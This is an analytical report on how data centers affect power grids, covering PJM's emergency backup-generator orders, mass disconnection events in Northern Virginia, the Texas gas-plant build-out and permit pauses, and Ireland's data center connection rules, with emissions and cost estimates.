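Such orders have mostly allowed power plants to exceed their pollution limits in emergencies, as Spotlight PA (2026) explains. The department began using them for customers' backup generators during a winter storm in January 2026. PJM also had one during a hot spell in May. PJM (2026) concluded afterward that it would have had to use the order if it had lost one critical power plant or line around Baltimore, Washington and Virginia.

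PJM came even closer to giving the order in July. From 5:32 to 8:20 p.m. on 2 July, it had a warning in effect for large customers across the Mid-Atlantic and Virginia to be ready to switch to backup generation within 15 minutes. It issued another for Virginia alone the next evening (PJM, 2026). Conditions on 2 July "nearly compelled" PJM to go ahead, according to the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), which extended the permission to 7 July. But PJM never gave the order in that heatwave or the one that began on 14 July.

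*Heatwaves intensify data centre crisis* (Alexander, 2026) reports instead that customers' generators ran for 1,799 hours beyond their permits during the two heatwaves and provided 9 GW of relief. Those numbers appear to describe power plants, not customers' generators. For the first heatwave, Dajewski counts 1,107 such hours at 94 generating units with 3.25 GW of capacity, all operating under a separate federal waiver for plants that sell power to the grid.

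The July heatwaves therefore provide good evidence that paying customers to draw less power from the grid can lower a record peak. They provide almost no evidence that a grid operator can move a whole region's data centers onto backup power, because PJM avoided blackouts without trying to do that.

### When too many sites leave at once

On 10 July 2024, data centers in Northern Virginia drawing about 1.5 GW disconnected from the grid at the same time. Blunt and Hiller (2026), in *A New Threat to Power Grids*, put the number of sites at about 70. No one had asked them to disconnect, and the grid wasn't short of power.

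The cause was a fault on a 230-kilovolt transmission line. A fault, such as a short circuit, makes the voltage dip for a fraction of a second until protective equipment isolates the line. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, found in its review that six faults occurred in 82 seconds as automatic equipment kept trying to restore the line. Because servers are sensitive to voltage dips, many of the data centers had control systems that counted them and switched to backup power after the third within a minute. Those data centers stayed on backup power until someone reconnected them to the grid by hand.

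Losing load can be as dangerous for a grid as losing a power plant. Generators keep producing for a moment after the demand disappears, so frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz and voltage rises too. Large swings can damage equipment or make other customers and plants disconnect. In 2024, PJM had few batteries available to absorb the imbalance and relied more on slower conventional plants, as Grid Status explains in *Byte Blackouts*.

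In February 2025, about 40 data centers disconnected from the grid, removing another 1.5 GW of load. On the morning of 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line out of service in Northern Virginia, and about 3.8 GW of load switched to backup power. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, calls this the largest load transfer in PJM's experience and attributes it to how data centers respond to voltage disturbances.

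According to PJM, voltage rose when the first 3 GW of load disconnected, and the high voltage caused about another gigawatt to disconnect. Demand on the PJM grid fell from 100.0 to 96.2 GW. Operators told power plants to reduce their output and restored the balance within nine minutes. NERC allows 30 minutes.

The 3.8 GW is also the best available evidence of how much load backup equipment can carry. It was more than Ember's 2.7 GW for the two Texas campuses, and over ten times what data centers may have contributed to PJM's paid program on 2 July. The equipment can take the load within moments, but PJM had no control over when the sites left the grid.

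Controlling the pace of switching also matters for planned relief. If PJM moved 3.8 GW onto backup evenly over the 15 minutes that its procedure allows, it would have to reduce other supply by about 250 MW a minute, which is far easier than absorbing the whole change at once. It would also have to stagger the return to the grid, since thousands of megawatts returning at the same time could start another emergency.

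PJM's remedy is a ride-through standard, which would require data centers to stay connected during brief, ordinary disturbances. Grid operators solved a similar problem at wind and solar plants, whose electronics also used to disconnect too easily. PJM and its members adopted voluntary guidelines for those plants in 2019.

Mandatory rules for data centers are coming, but slowly. NERC issued its highest level of alert about large computing loads before the summer of 2026, according to WDAD. On 16 July, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to write enforceable standards and submit the first set by 31 December 2026. PJM expects the requirements for riding through voltage and frequency disturbances to follow only in 2027, so the first set won't prevent another event like the one on 22 July.

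### Who can order the switch

By late 2026, grid operators' powers ranged from paid contracts to emergency orders that last a few days:

| Arrangement | Who can order the switch | Notice | Consequence of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM's paid demand response | PJM | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Charges for falling short |
| Federal emergency order | PJM, through local utilities, after the energy secretary declares an emergency | About 15 minutes | No fine in the order, but possibly disconnection |
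| Texas's Senate Bill 6 | ERCOT, through local utilities | "Reasonable" notice | Utilities can cut off newer sites during rolling blackouts |
| British proposals | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

PJM's most dependable tool is its paid program, because customers have agreed to it in advance and know how much notice they will get. But the program is voluntary, and most data centers have not joined.

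The federal order applies even to sites that never signed up, but it exempts backup generators that serve critical needs, such as those at hospitals, emergency call centers, military sites and water treatment plants. PJM may use the order only after it has used its other generation and demand response and would otherwise have to cut off ordinary customers. The order expires within days, so PJM has to apply for a new one before each emergency.

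Enforcement is less certain. When it applied for the May order, PJM (2026) asked for utilities to have the express right to disconnect data centers, which would automatically switch the sites to backup power. Bryson repeated the request in June. The July order let PJM call on utilities to implement it "as needed" but didn't mention disconnection. Disconnecting a site is also risky, because the servers go down if the generators fail to start.

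The order also bars PJM from counting the generators as capacity, the plants and contracts it lines up in advance to meet peak demand. The order therefore doesn't let PJM plan for fewer power plants, however much load it could move. A generator enrolled in the paid program does count as capacity.

PJM has tried to obtain standing authority to curtail data centers in emergencies. In July, its board proposed such curtailment for large customers that hadn't brought matching new generation, along with an auction for new power plants (Howland, 2026, *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*). FERC rejected most of the plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

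The objection about authority is hard to resolve. States regulate the supply of power to end users, and PJM covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. A rule that PJM can't impose on its own might need the agreement of many state regulators.

FERC has meanwhile been pressing grid operators to fix their rules for large customers. Commissioner David LaCerte said in June that the agency would dictate solutions if they failed to do so, Howland (2026) reported in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*. Patel (2026) reports in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* that five grid operators have since submitted extensive reforms.

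PJM's November filing differs from its rejected plan. It would study requests from large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review, as Howland (2026) explained in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. That could match new demand with new supply sooner, but a faster study doesn't by itself give PJM the right to switch a data center to backup power. Other grid operators' filings put more emphasis on flexible demand and on customers that bring their own capacity.

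Texas can act more easily because ERCOT operates within one state and mostly outside FERC's authority. The state's 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, covers customers of 75 MW or more. When ERCOT has used nearly all its other tools in an emergency, it can have utilities require these customers to start their backup generators or cut their load, if the generators can carry at least half of the site's demand. Sites that connect after 2025 must also have equipment that lets the utility cut them off during rolling blackouts, so one that refused to switch to its generators could lose grid power anyway.

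The law also calls for a paid service in which large customers cut their demand with at least a day's notice. The service excludes customers that already cut back when prices rise. This addresses the baseline problem, because ERCOT would otherwise pay for cuts that customers would have made anyway.

In July 2026 the Texas utility commission applied the law to a data center beside a wind farm. Wilden (2026), in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*, reports that the final order requires rapid curtailment in grid emergencies and limits the site's participation in demand response programs. If the data center stops using wind power during an emergency, the wind farm can send that power through the grid to other customers. This relief depends on wind unless the data center also has dispatchable power. Curtailment is a condition of the commission's approval, so a site that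 ignored it would presumably put that approval at risk. Wilden suggests that the order could become a template for other large sites that take power directly from a generator.

Britain is at an earlier stage. Its government has consulted on writing demand flexibility into data centers' grid connection agreements, Alexander reports, and in February 2026 Ofgem began a program to reform connections for large users. The Green Software Foundation sees that program as a chance to move flexible data centers beyond trials if Ofgem designs the incentives well.

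Britain could build on the non-firm connections that local network companies have offered since 2023, which have an agreed limit on curtailment. A developer can use that limit to work out how much battery or generator capacity to buy. If a contract allowed 100 hours of curtailment a year but never more than four hours at a time, the 400 MWh battery could fully cover a 100 MW site, provided it had time to recharge between calls. If the same 100 hours could come in eight-hour blocks, the site would need twice the storage or a set of engines.

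## What does onsite power cost in emissions and money?

A gas plant that runs for 50 hours of grid emergencies a year emits about 23 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt. If the same plant runs all year, it emits about 4,000 tons. Ember's comparison with load shifting is about emergency use, but many developers in Texas are building gas plants as their main supply.

Ember accepts that the value of onsite generation depends on what companies build. According to EcoPortal, Ember warns in the study that impatient developers will turn to gas, raising emissions, and that households will pay duplicated costs.

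### Announced, permitted and operating plants

Ember cites about 40 GW of announced onsite generation in Texas, but an announcement commits a developer to very little. Jenny Martos, who tracks gas plants at the nonprofit Global Energy Monitor, says it is "nearly impossible" to guess which proposals have a real chance, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects*.

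An air permit is firmer evidence, though a project that has one may still lack engines, money or a pipeline. Michael Thomas, who runs Cleanview, counted about 26 GW of onsite gas permitted for Texas data centers by 20 November 2026 (Thomas 2026, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*).

| Stage | Area | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | United States | More than 100 GW in October 2026 |
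| Announced | Texas | About 40 GW |
| Permitted, gas only | Texas | About 26 GW in November 2026 |
| Operating by the end of 2027 (Cleanview's forecast) | United States | 5 to 13 GW |
| Operating by 2028 (SemiAnalysis' forecast) | United States | 40 GW |

Thomas (2026), *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, gives the national total of announcements. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* gives the lower forecast, which reaches 13 GW only if every project with a signed tenant opens on time. The higher forecast comes from SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published *US Grid Constraints*. Latitude Media's *A major fault line runs through the data center debate* describes the capacity in that forecast as mostly gas.

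Both forecasts can be right only if capacity at least triples in about a year. Cleanview's range may already be too low, since Thomas reports that capacity under construction roughly quadrupled between June and October. Even so, the plants operating nationwide at the end of 2027 will probably have at most half the capacity that Texas alone has permitted.

### The Texas permit pause

Texas politics could slow the next round of plants. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to stop approving data center connections to the main grid until they had audited the waiting projects (Webb, 2026, *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*). ERCOT then postponed naming the projects that qualified for its first batch of approvals (Warner and Thornton, 2026). The audit covers, among other things, how much each project would rely on the grid and how much on its own generation,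 according to the law firm Linklaters.

Abbott wanted developers to build their own power plants. But on 21 September he also told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which issues air permits, to pause approvals for data center projects, which blocked this alternative to a grid connection too. Some permitting continued at first. Two environmental groups found 35 permitting actions in the following weeks, according to Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*.

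On 3 November, Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. Ten days later, Abbott's office told the commission that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and the commission resumed reviewing permits (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*).

The commission approved 2.9 GW within days and about 5 GW by the end of that week, according to *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026). Half of the 5 GW is for Stargate Frontier, a campus that Vantage Data Centers is building for OpenAI. Its new permit allows 620 gas engines totaling 2,582 MW, up from 210 engines and 709 MW.

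Abbott remains governor until 19 January 2027. If Hinojosa then orders a new pause, it will stop further approvals but probably won't cancel permits companies already hold. The November rush has therefore made much of the 26 GW harder to undo.

The audit matters more for grid relief. ERCOT plans to report its findings on 10 December, and the utility commission is due to discuss them a week later. If Texas issues air permits freely but keeps grid connections scarce, developers will build plants that run all year and so can't provide extra relief in an emergency.

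### Fifty hours or all year

The emissions from onsite gas power depend heavily on how long the plants run. Fermi America, for example, applied to build 6 GW of gas power at Project Matador, its planned campus in the Texas Panhandle, according to Oil & Gas Watch. The plants could release up to 24 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to Route Fifty's *In the West Texas oil patch, companies plan gas power plants* (2026). Nearly all of that would be carbon dioxide.

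running all year = 24 million tons ÷ 6,000 MW = 4,000 tons per MW

running for 50 hours = 4,000 tons × 50 ÷ 8,760 = 23 tons per MW

A diesel generator emits perhaps 70% more carbon dioxide per MWh than these turbines, but running one for 50 hours would emit only about 40 tons per MW. The 2.7 GW of onsite power in Ember's Texas comparison would emit about 62,000 tons if it ran on gas for 50 hours, and 10.8 million tons if it ran on gas for a full year.

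The net increase in emissions is smaller, because a data center without its own plant would draw power from a grid that also burns fuel. If grid power emitted 0.3 tons per MWh on average, supplying a constant 1 MW load would emit about 2,600 tons a year. Onsite gas would emit 4,000 tons, so switching to it would add 1,400. In an emergency the difference is close to zero, since nearly every gas plant on the grid is already running.

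Estimates of total emissions from the Texas build-out vary widely:

| Estimate | What it counts | Tons of greenhouse gases a year |
|---|---|---|
| Inside Climate News | A handful of the largest projects | Over 100 million |
| Floodlight | Nine permits | Over 130 million |
| Environmental Integrity Project | 32 planned plants of at least 100 MW | Over 287 million |

Seven projects listed by Inside Climate News total 117 million tons. The largest is GW Ranch in West Texas, at 33 million, followed by Matador and a 22-million-ton project in Southeast Texas. Some of the seven are still at the application stage. The Texas Tribune, which published the count by the newsroom Floodlight, notes that plants usually emit less than their permits allow.

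The highest estimate, 287 million tons, comes from an environmental watchdog and appears in The Texas Tribune (2026). It is best read as an upper limit. At Matador's emission rate, about 72 GW of gas plants would emit that much, far more than the 40 GW that Ember cites. The 26 GW with permits would emit about 104 million tons if every unit ran at full power all year.

A national estimate finds that 99 proposed plants would emit about 318 million metric tons a year if they ran at industry-standard rates, according to Fortune (2026). That is about a fifth of the US power industry's 2025 emissions, and the share would rise to as much as a third if the plants ran at full output. The standard rate therefore seems to be roughly 60% to 65% of full output. A data center's load is flatter than a city's, so a plant serving a data center could run above that rate unless its owner installs many spare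 units.

The type of plant also matters. A combined-cycle plant uses the hot exhaust from a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine, so it gets more electricity from the same fuel. Manufacturers have a long backlog of orders for this equipment, so developers have turned to engines and simple-cycle turbines, which waste the exhaust heat but arrive sooner. Inside Climate News reports that engines and simple-cycle turbines make up nearly half of the generating technology in gas proposals for US data centers.

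### Air pollution near the plant

Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a plant emits it, but other pollutants do most of their harm nearby. Hot combustion turns nitrogen in the air into nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Fuel that doesn't burn completely leaves carbon monoxide, soot and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. Catalysts in the exhaust remove much of this pollution if the owner installs and maintains them.

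A data center site outside San Antonio has a permit for 206 gas generators totaling 519 MW. They may release 133 tons of fine particles and 10 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to The Texas Tribune. The much larger GW Ranch may release over 12,000 tons of air pollutants a year, Oil & Gas Watch reports. GW Ranch is in a thinly populated county, so each ton of soot it emits will reach fewer people than a ton emitted beside a city.

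The San Antonio developer applied for its permit two days before Christmas and received it in January. Many projects of up to about 500 MW receive permits within a month, according to Route Fifty. The Texas Tribune's *Planned Texas data centers could emit significant pollution* (2026) found that Texas has also let data centers start up hundreds of pollution sources without public notice or an environmental review, so neighbors may learn of the engines only after the state has approved them.

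If a plant burns diesel, running it only in emergencies helps local air less than it helps the climate. US rules allow a typical large emergency diesel engine to emit a combined 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel per kilowatt-hour, while a gas engine with good catalysts might emit 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides.

diesel for 50 hours = 6.4 kg per MWh × 50 hours = 320 kg per MW

clean gas engine all year = 0.1 kg per MWh × 8,760 hours = 876 kg per MW

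So running a diesel engine for 50 hours could release over a third as much of these pollutants as a clean gas engine does in a year. The hot, sunny afternoons that strain the grid also produce the most smog. Virginia's data centers are clustered near homes, and diesel engines there ran in the July 2026 heat. Modern exhaust treatment cuts a diesel engine's nitrogen oxide emissions by about 90%, so a grid operator that plans to call on backup generators has good reason to require it.

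### The developers' case for gas

Developers mainly want gas because it lets them open sooner. Onsite power is often much more expensive than grid power, according to SemiAnalysis, but electricity is a small part of what an AI data center costs to run. If onsite power cost an extra $50 per MWh, a 70 MW site would pay about $31 million more a year. At the chip prices Google agreed with SpaceX, that site could bring in around $14 million of revenue a day, so it could cover the first year's extra cost by opening three days earlier. If only a tenth of the revenue were profit, it would need to open 22 days earlier.

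Grid power also comes with financial conditions. Utilities often want large deposits, letters of credit or a promise to pay for new generation whether or not the data center uses it. SemiAnalysis reports that some utilities face no penalty if they then deliver the power late. Dagan Baroco of Circe Energy, a developer in West Texas, says that "securing a utility queue position is not enough" (Oladimeji (2026), *Circe Energy Lands 2GW Gas Capacity Deal for Texas Data Center Development*).

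Gas can also run day and night, which matters to a site with no grid connection. Developers buy spare machines to get that reliability. Circe has ordered 2 GW of generators for a campus that it expects to reach 1.1 GW by 2030, though some of the surplus may be for later growth. Enchanted Rock, which sells gas generators, advertises "speed-to-power measured in months, not years" and lower emissions than diesel. Its emissions claim is fair for each hour of running, but a gas engine that runs all year still emits about 100 times as much carbon dioxide as a diesel generator that runs for 50 hours.

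Large customers seem convinced that onsite power is worthwhile. Anthropic and Meta have each signed deals with Enchanted Rock for 300 to 500 MW, according to SemiAnalysis. In December, Proctor (2026) reported another order of that size in *ERock Will Supply Generators for 486-MW Texas Data Center Campus*.

Gas plants are not always quick, though. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant. Nebius had agreed to deliver computing worth $17.4 billion to Microsoft in nine stages, and Cleanview reports that seven of those stages depended on the plant opening in 2026.

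Supporters of grid connection think developers are giving up on it too early. *The Case for Grid-Connected Data Centers* (Cohen, Sylla and Choudhary, RMI, 2026) argues that it is cleaner, cheaper and fast enough. In February 2026, Thomas cited Google as proof that a company can build large data centers quickly without onsite gas. That evidence is now weaker because Google is installing 930 MW of off-grid gas turbines at a campus in Armstrong County, Texas.

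### Who pays when a site has two supplies?

Most companies that want to build off the grid admit that they hope to connect eventually, according to Latitude Media. Such a company pays for a power plant first and a grid connection later. The plant may then serve as backup, which is the arrangement Ember's comparison assumes. If it keeps running all year instead, the utility still has to build and maintain a connection that is nearly idle.

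Whether other customers lose depends on who pays for the lines. Suppose a regional network costs $1 billion a year to own and maintain, and customers pay for it through a charge on the 50 TWh they use. A data center that draws a constant 1 GW would use another 8.8 TWh a year.

| What the data center does | Network cost per year | Energy sold | Charge per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays off the grid | $1.0 billion | 50 TWh | $20 |
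| Connects and uses onsite power at the peak, so the network needs no upgrade | $1.0 billion | 58.8 TWh | $17 |
| Connects with no onsite power, and the upgrade costs $300 million a year | $1.3 billion | 58.8 TWh | $22 |
| Gets the same upgrade, then runs almost entirely on its own plant | $1.3 billion | 50 TWh | $26 |

Other customers gain in the second case, because the data center helps pay for lines that would have existed anyway. They lose the most in the last case, where they pay for an upgrade that hardly anyone uses. In this example, they break even if the upgrade costs about $175 million a year, the amount the data center pays in network charges at the original rate.

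Real charges are more complicated, and customers can reduce some of them by drawing less power at peak times. Texas has traditionally divided transmission costs according to how much power each customer draws from the grid at the peak of each of the four summer months. A data center that runs its engines during those peaks can avoid most of the charge while using the lines for the rest of the year. This saves the network money in the long run if it avoids the need for new lines, but existing lines still cost the same, so other customers have to pay the data center's share.

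Regulators can prevent much of this by making the data center pay for its connection up front. Abbott proposed such a requirement in June 2026, according to The Real Deal's *Abbott targets data centers with surprise push for statewide regulations* (2026). The deposits and payment guarantees that developers complain about also help by covering the utility's costs if a site never uses the power it requested.

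Another approach is for a sister company of the utility to borrow the money, build plants for one data center and sell the electricity to the utility, which resells it to that customer. Latitude Media's *Can GenCos solve the data center power problem?* explains that this separation is meant to keep ordinary customers from financing the plants or bearing the loss if the project fails. The arrangement doesn't settle who pays for the transmission lines.

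A data center that uses no grid power can still raise other people's energy bills by buying gas. Rissman and Gimon (2026) of Energy Innovation argue in *Behind-the-meter data center gas plants will raise US energy bills* that off-grid data centers that rely on gas will raise energy costs for homes and businesses. If the 26 GW permitted in Texas ran all year, it would burn roughly 4.5 billion cubic feet of gas a day, around 4% of US production. Data centers on the grid also increase demand for gas, but wind and solar farms supply part of their power. Emergency plants would hardly affect the price of gas, because they would run for only 50 hours, less than 1% of the year.

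### Cleaner sites

Solar panels and batteries run without fuel or exhaust emissions, but few developers rely on them alone. At Meitner in Texas, one of the cleaner large projects, Google and the energy developer Intersect still include gas, probably because storing enough energy for rare bad weather is expensive. A 100 MW site would need 7,200 MWh of storage to get through three days with almost no sun or wind, 18 times the 400 MWh it needs for a four-hour peak. A gas plant can cover those days more cheaply and stay off for most of the year.

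Such a site's emissions depend on the share of its electricity that comes from gas. At Matador's rate, a site that gets 40% of its power from gas emits 1,600 tons per MW a year, and one that gets 10% emits 400. Solar panels and batteries don't guarantee emissions this low. *The Great Power Secession* (Hester, 2026) reports that GW Ranch also plans both, along with 7.65 GW of gas, and has the largest greenhouse gas total of any project on Inside Climate News' list.

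The data center company DayOne has a 1.5 GW agreement for solar power and batteries in Malaysia. If all 1.5 GW is solar panels, and they average about 17% of their rated output, they would supply about 2.2 TWh a year, enough for a constant load of 250 MW. That would avoid about a million tons of emissions a year compared with gas turbines like Matador's. Only panels and batteries at the data centers would count as onsite power.

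How much the grid could rely on such a project would depend on its storage. A 250 MW data center living on solar power alone would need about 3,750 MWh of batteries to get through 15 hours without useful sun, and more after a cloudy day. If it stayed connected to the grid and stopped drawing power from it only during a three-hour evening emergency, 750 MWh would be enough.

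## Why does Ireland stand out?

Ireland stands out mainly for how heavily data centers load its grid. According to EcoPortal, Ember estimates that they account for 19% of the country's peak demand now and will account for 24% by 2030. Ireland is probably also one of the two markets where load shifting would help most, but only in percentage terms. A cut of about 0.7% of Ireland's peak is less than 50 MW, and a single large data center draws several times as much.

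Data centers used 23% of Ireland's electricity in 2025, but their share of peak demand is lower. The two shares differ because other demand climbs on winter evenings while data center demand is flat, according to EirGrid's *All-Island Resource Adequacy Assessment 2026-2035 Inputs & Assumptions for Ireland*. Collins (2026) writes in *Ireland’s data center electricity consumption rises 360% in ten years* that data centers are on course to use as much power as all Irish homes combined.

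Ember's percentages seem to refer to power drawn, not to capacity. EirGrid has forecast that data centers will use 9.4 TWh in 2025 and 14.6 TWh in 2034, according to Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU). Those totals average 1.07 GW and 1.67 GW over the year. The first is 18% of Ireland's record peak of 6.024 GW, set on 8 January 2025. The second is 24% of 7 GW, which EirGrid expected the peak to pass by 2034, according to Silicon Republic's *EirGrid signals ‘challenging’ times for Ireland’s electricity supply* (2025).

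Ember and EirGrid nearly agree on data centers' current share, but Ember projects that it will reach 24% about four years sooner than EirGrid does. Linear interpolation between EirGrid's figures gives 21% in 2030, which would still put the cut from load shifting slightly above Ember's 0.6% threshold. Ireland's 24% is therefore better supported than Malaysia's 25%.

### The relief in megawatts

The megawatt figures in this example are illustrative and don't come from Ember. If the peak grows steadily from the 2025 record to 7 GW in 2034, it will be about 6.5 GW in 2030. Data centers would draw 24% of that, or 1,560 MW.

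| Measure | Relief | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting 3% of the load | 47 MW | 0.7% |
| Onsite power for a quarter of the load | 390 MW | 6% |
| Onsite power for half of the load | 780 MW | 12% |
| Onsite power for the whole load | 1,560 MW | 24% |

Onsite power would have to carry only 15% of the load, about 230 MW, to give five times as much relief as load shifting.

The 47 MW estimate may be too low, because Ember describes its 3% as a share of capacity. If data centers run at 50% to 68% of capacity, the shiftable load would be about 70 to 95 MW.

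These amounts look less trivial next to the shortage EirGrid expects. In its more cautious forecast, Ireland will lack about 200 MW of generating capacity from 2029 and more than 400 MW in 2034. Load shifting could fill between a quarter and a half of the 2029 gap, and onsite power for a quarter of the load could fill nearly all of the 2034 gap.

Irish data centers seem unlikely to be able to shift 20% of their load, the share that Ember's figures imply for the Texas campuses. Doing so would free about 310 MW without any generators. Companies signed most of Ireland's data center contracts before the boom in AI training, when they were building mainly for cloud services. Ireland's electricity demand also peaks in winter, when turning down the chillers would save little power and solar panels would supply none on a January evening.

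### How Dublin filled up

Irish governments have used tax incentives and new infrastructure to attract foreign companies for decades, as AlgorithmWatch's *What Ireland’s Data Center Crisis Means for the EU’s AI Sovereignty Plans* recounts. American technology companies set up their European bases in Ireland in the 1980s and 1990s. After the 2008 financial crisis, they added data centers around Dublin, where undersea cables link them to the United States. By 2017, the government had made data center growth part of its industrial planning.

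As a result, Ireland's data centers are concentrated around Dublin. KPMG's *The value of data centres to Ireland* (2026) places 69 of the country's 72 data center buildings, and 99% of their computing capacity, in the Greater Dublin Area. (The Irish Times counts 121 data centers in the country, perhaps because it includes smaller ones.) Data centers use about half of all metered electricity in Dublin and neighboring Meath, according to *Re-balancing the digital bargain*, an analysis by the Irish law firm Philip Lee. The analysis also cites estimates by the European Commission's research center that data centers used 18% of Ireland's electricity in 2022, compared with 5.2% of the Netherlands' and 3% of Germany's.

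Virginia's data centers use a similar share of that state's electricity, but Virginia belongs to the PJM grid, whose July 2026 peak was 27 times Ireland's record. When 3.8 GW of data centers dropped off PJM that month, demand fell by less than 4%. Ireland can rely only on Northern Ireland and a few undersea power cables for outside support. If a fault near Dublin made every Irish data center switch to backup power at once, the country would lose nearly a fifth of its load at the winter peak, and a larger share on a summer night. EirGrid is developing rules that would require data centers to stay connected through such faults.

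The public debate began in 2021, when a senior EirGrid executive commented on how much power data centers use, according to The Irish Times' *Power-hungry data centres fuel increasingly fractious debate about squeezed national grid* (2026). That year the CRU told network companies to judge each new data center partly on whether it could provide its own dispatchable generation or storage equal to its full demand. By the end of June 2025, only one new data center had met the requirements and signed a contract, according to EirGrid's *All-Island Resource Adequacy Assessment 2026–2035*.

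The limits stopped most new contracts, but they didn't stop growth. Data centers' share of national electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024 and 23% a year later. (Philip Lee gives the rise in consumption over a decade as 460%, while Collins gives 360%. The lower figure matches the rise in their share from 5% to 23%, so the two may measure different things.)

Growth continued because of older contracts. Data centers and other large technology sites hold contracts for about 2,400 megavolt-amperes (MVA), the unit EirGrid uses for grid connections. For a data center, one MVA is close to one megawatt (MW). Data centers draw about 1,150 MW, or 19% of the peak, which is less than half of what these contracts allow. They could roughly double their demand without new connections, and almost all the extra load would be in greater Dublin.

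### A tight supply until 2028

Newstalk, an Irish radio station, ran Wilson's report under the headline "Data centres causing Irish grid to go 'into emergency mode'". EirGrid's own assessment from February 2026 is less alarming, but it still forecasts a shortfall in reliability. Ireland's standard allows three hours a year in which supply is likely to fall short of demand, and EirGrid expects the country to miss that standard from 2026 to 2028, even in the less cautious of its two forecasts.

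A shortfall in this calculation doesn't necessarily mean a blackout. The lowest level of alert has no immediate effect on customers, and EirGrid has bought temporary emergency generators and kept old plants open. It may use these only in emergencies, not to supply growing demand.

Data centers are only part of the cause of Ireland's forecast power deficits. Old power plants are closing, and new ones are late, as is the Celtic interconnector, a power cable to France now due in 2028. From 2029, the less cautious forecast shows a surplus, while the more cautious one shows deficits of 200 to 400 MW. EirGrid thinks the more cautious forecast is the wiser guide. That forecast assumes, among other things, that some new plants may run for only 1,500 hours a year. By 2035, about 3,200 MW of Ireland's conventional plants will be more than 30 years old, so the deficit could grow if they break down more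 often.

EirGrid expected Irish electricity demand to grow by 45% between 2023 and 2034, according to Silicon Republic. According to the CRU's figures, data centers would use twice as much electricity in 2034 as in 2023, and would make up 31% of total demand. Together, these numbers imply that data centers account for about half of the growth, and electric cars, heat pumps, new homes and industry for the rest.

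That forecast covers only data centers that already have contracts. An industry survey by the electricity and gas network companies found potential for another 5.8 GW by about 2040, according to a seminar presentation from the Economic and Social Research Institute (ESRI, 2026). At 70% utilization, those sites would draw about 4.1 GW, two and a half times what contracted data centers will draw in 2034. The Irish Times' *New data centres may need additional electricity supply* (2025) compares the 5.8 GW with the country's record peak demand of 6.024 GW. But the survey measures interest rather than firm projects, so the 31% forecast is a much better guide.

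### What EirGrid can already call on

In an emergency, EirGrid can require large users to cut demand (mandatory demand curtailment). Data centers would presumably switch to backup generators, which could in principle take most of their load off the grid. EirGrid leaves this reduction out of its supply forecasts because it regards the cuts as an emergency measure.

A few data centers have also agreed to reduce demand before EirGrid has to issue an alert. EirGrid says their number is small and that data center flexibility is still developing.

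Data centers' backup batteries can help the grid in a different way, by providing reserve power. A grid must always hold some power in reserve in case a large plant fails, and gas plants usually provide it by running below full output. Batteries can respond faster and burn no fuel on standby. Microsoft's site in Dublin provides this service. Energy Systems Catapult also describes work with Digital Realty and Enel X, the energy services arm of the Italian utility Enel, and reports an estimate that each megawatt of battery capacity can save about 4,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year.

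That estimate is high. A megawatt of gas turbines running all year emits about 4,000 tons, so the battery would have to displace gas power at least equal to its own rating at all times. This is possible for the first batteries on a grid, because a gas plant may have to keep several megawatts running to hold one megawatt in reserve. Later batteries would save less, since fewer gas plants would still be running to provide reserve. The service also adds little to the relief in the table, because backup batteries last only minutes.

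### What a new data center must build

In December 2025 the CRU replaced its 2021 limits with a policy that lets data centers connect if they bring enough power with them. The rules depend on the size of the connection:

| Connection | Generation or storage | New renewable power |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 MVA | None | None |
| 1 MVA to under 10 MVA | Behind the meter, enough for the whole connection | 80% of annual use |
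| 10 MVA or more | Onsite or nearby, on its own meter, enough for the whole connection | 80% of annual use |

For large sites, "nearby" refers to the electrical network, not distance. Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025) explains that developers should try to connect the generator at the same point on the grid as the data center. Several data centers may share one plant if the network company agrees. The plant must be dispatchable and sell its power in the wholesale market that Ireland shares with Northern Ireland.

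The separate meter largely solves the baseline problem, because EirGrid won't have to guess what a site would otherwise have drawn. A large Irish site will draw its full load from the grid at all times while its generator sells to the grid as a power plant. EirGrid can see and plan for both amounts. The generator adds supply rather than cutting the site's draw, so it isn't onsite power in the strict sense, but it has the same effect during a shortage.

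The plant also needs a higher power rating than the data center. Planners count each type of equipment at less than its full rating, to allow for breakdowns and batteries that run empty. If they counted a gas plant at 90% and a four-hour battery at 40%, a 100 MW data center would need 111 MW of gas plant or 250 MW of batteries. Wind and solar farms can reduce the requirement only by the small amount that planners count on them to supply at the peak.

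A generator whose permit limits its operating hours generally wouldn't qualify, which rules out most emergency diesel engines. The data center can't reach full load until the plant is working. Philip Lee notes that if the plant later proves unreliable, the network company can shrink the site's connection or make it non-firm. PJM has no comparable control over the data centers on its grid.

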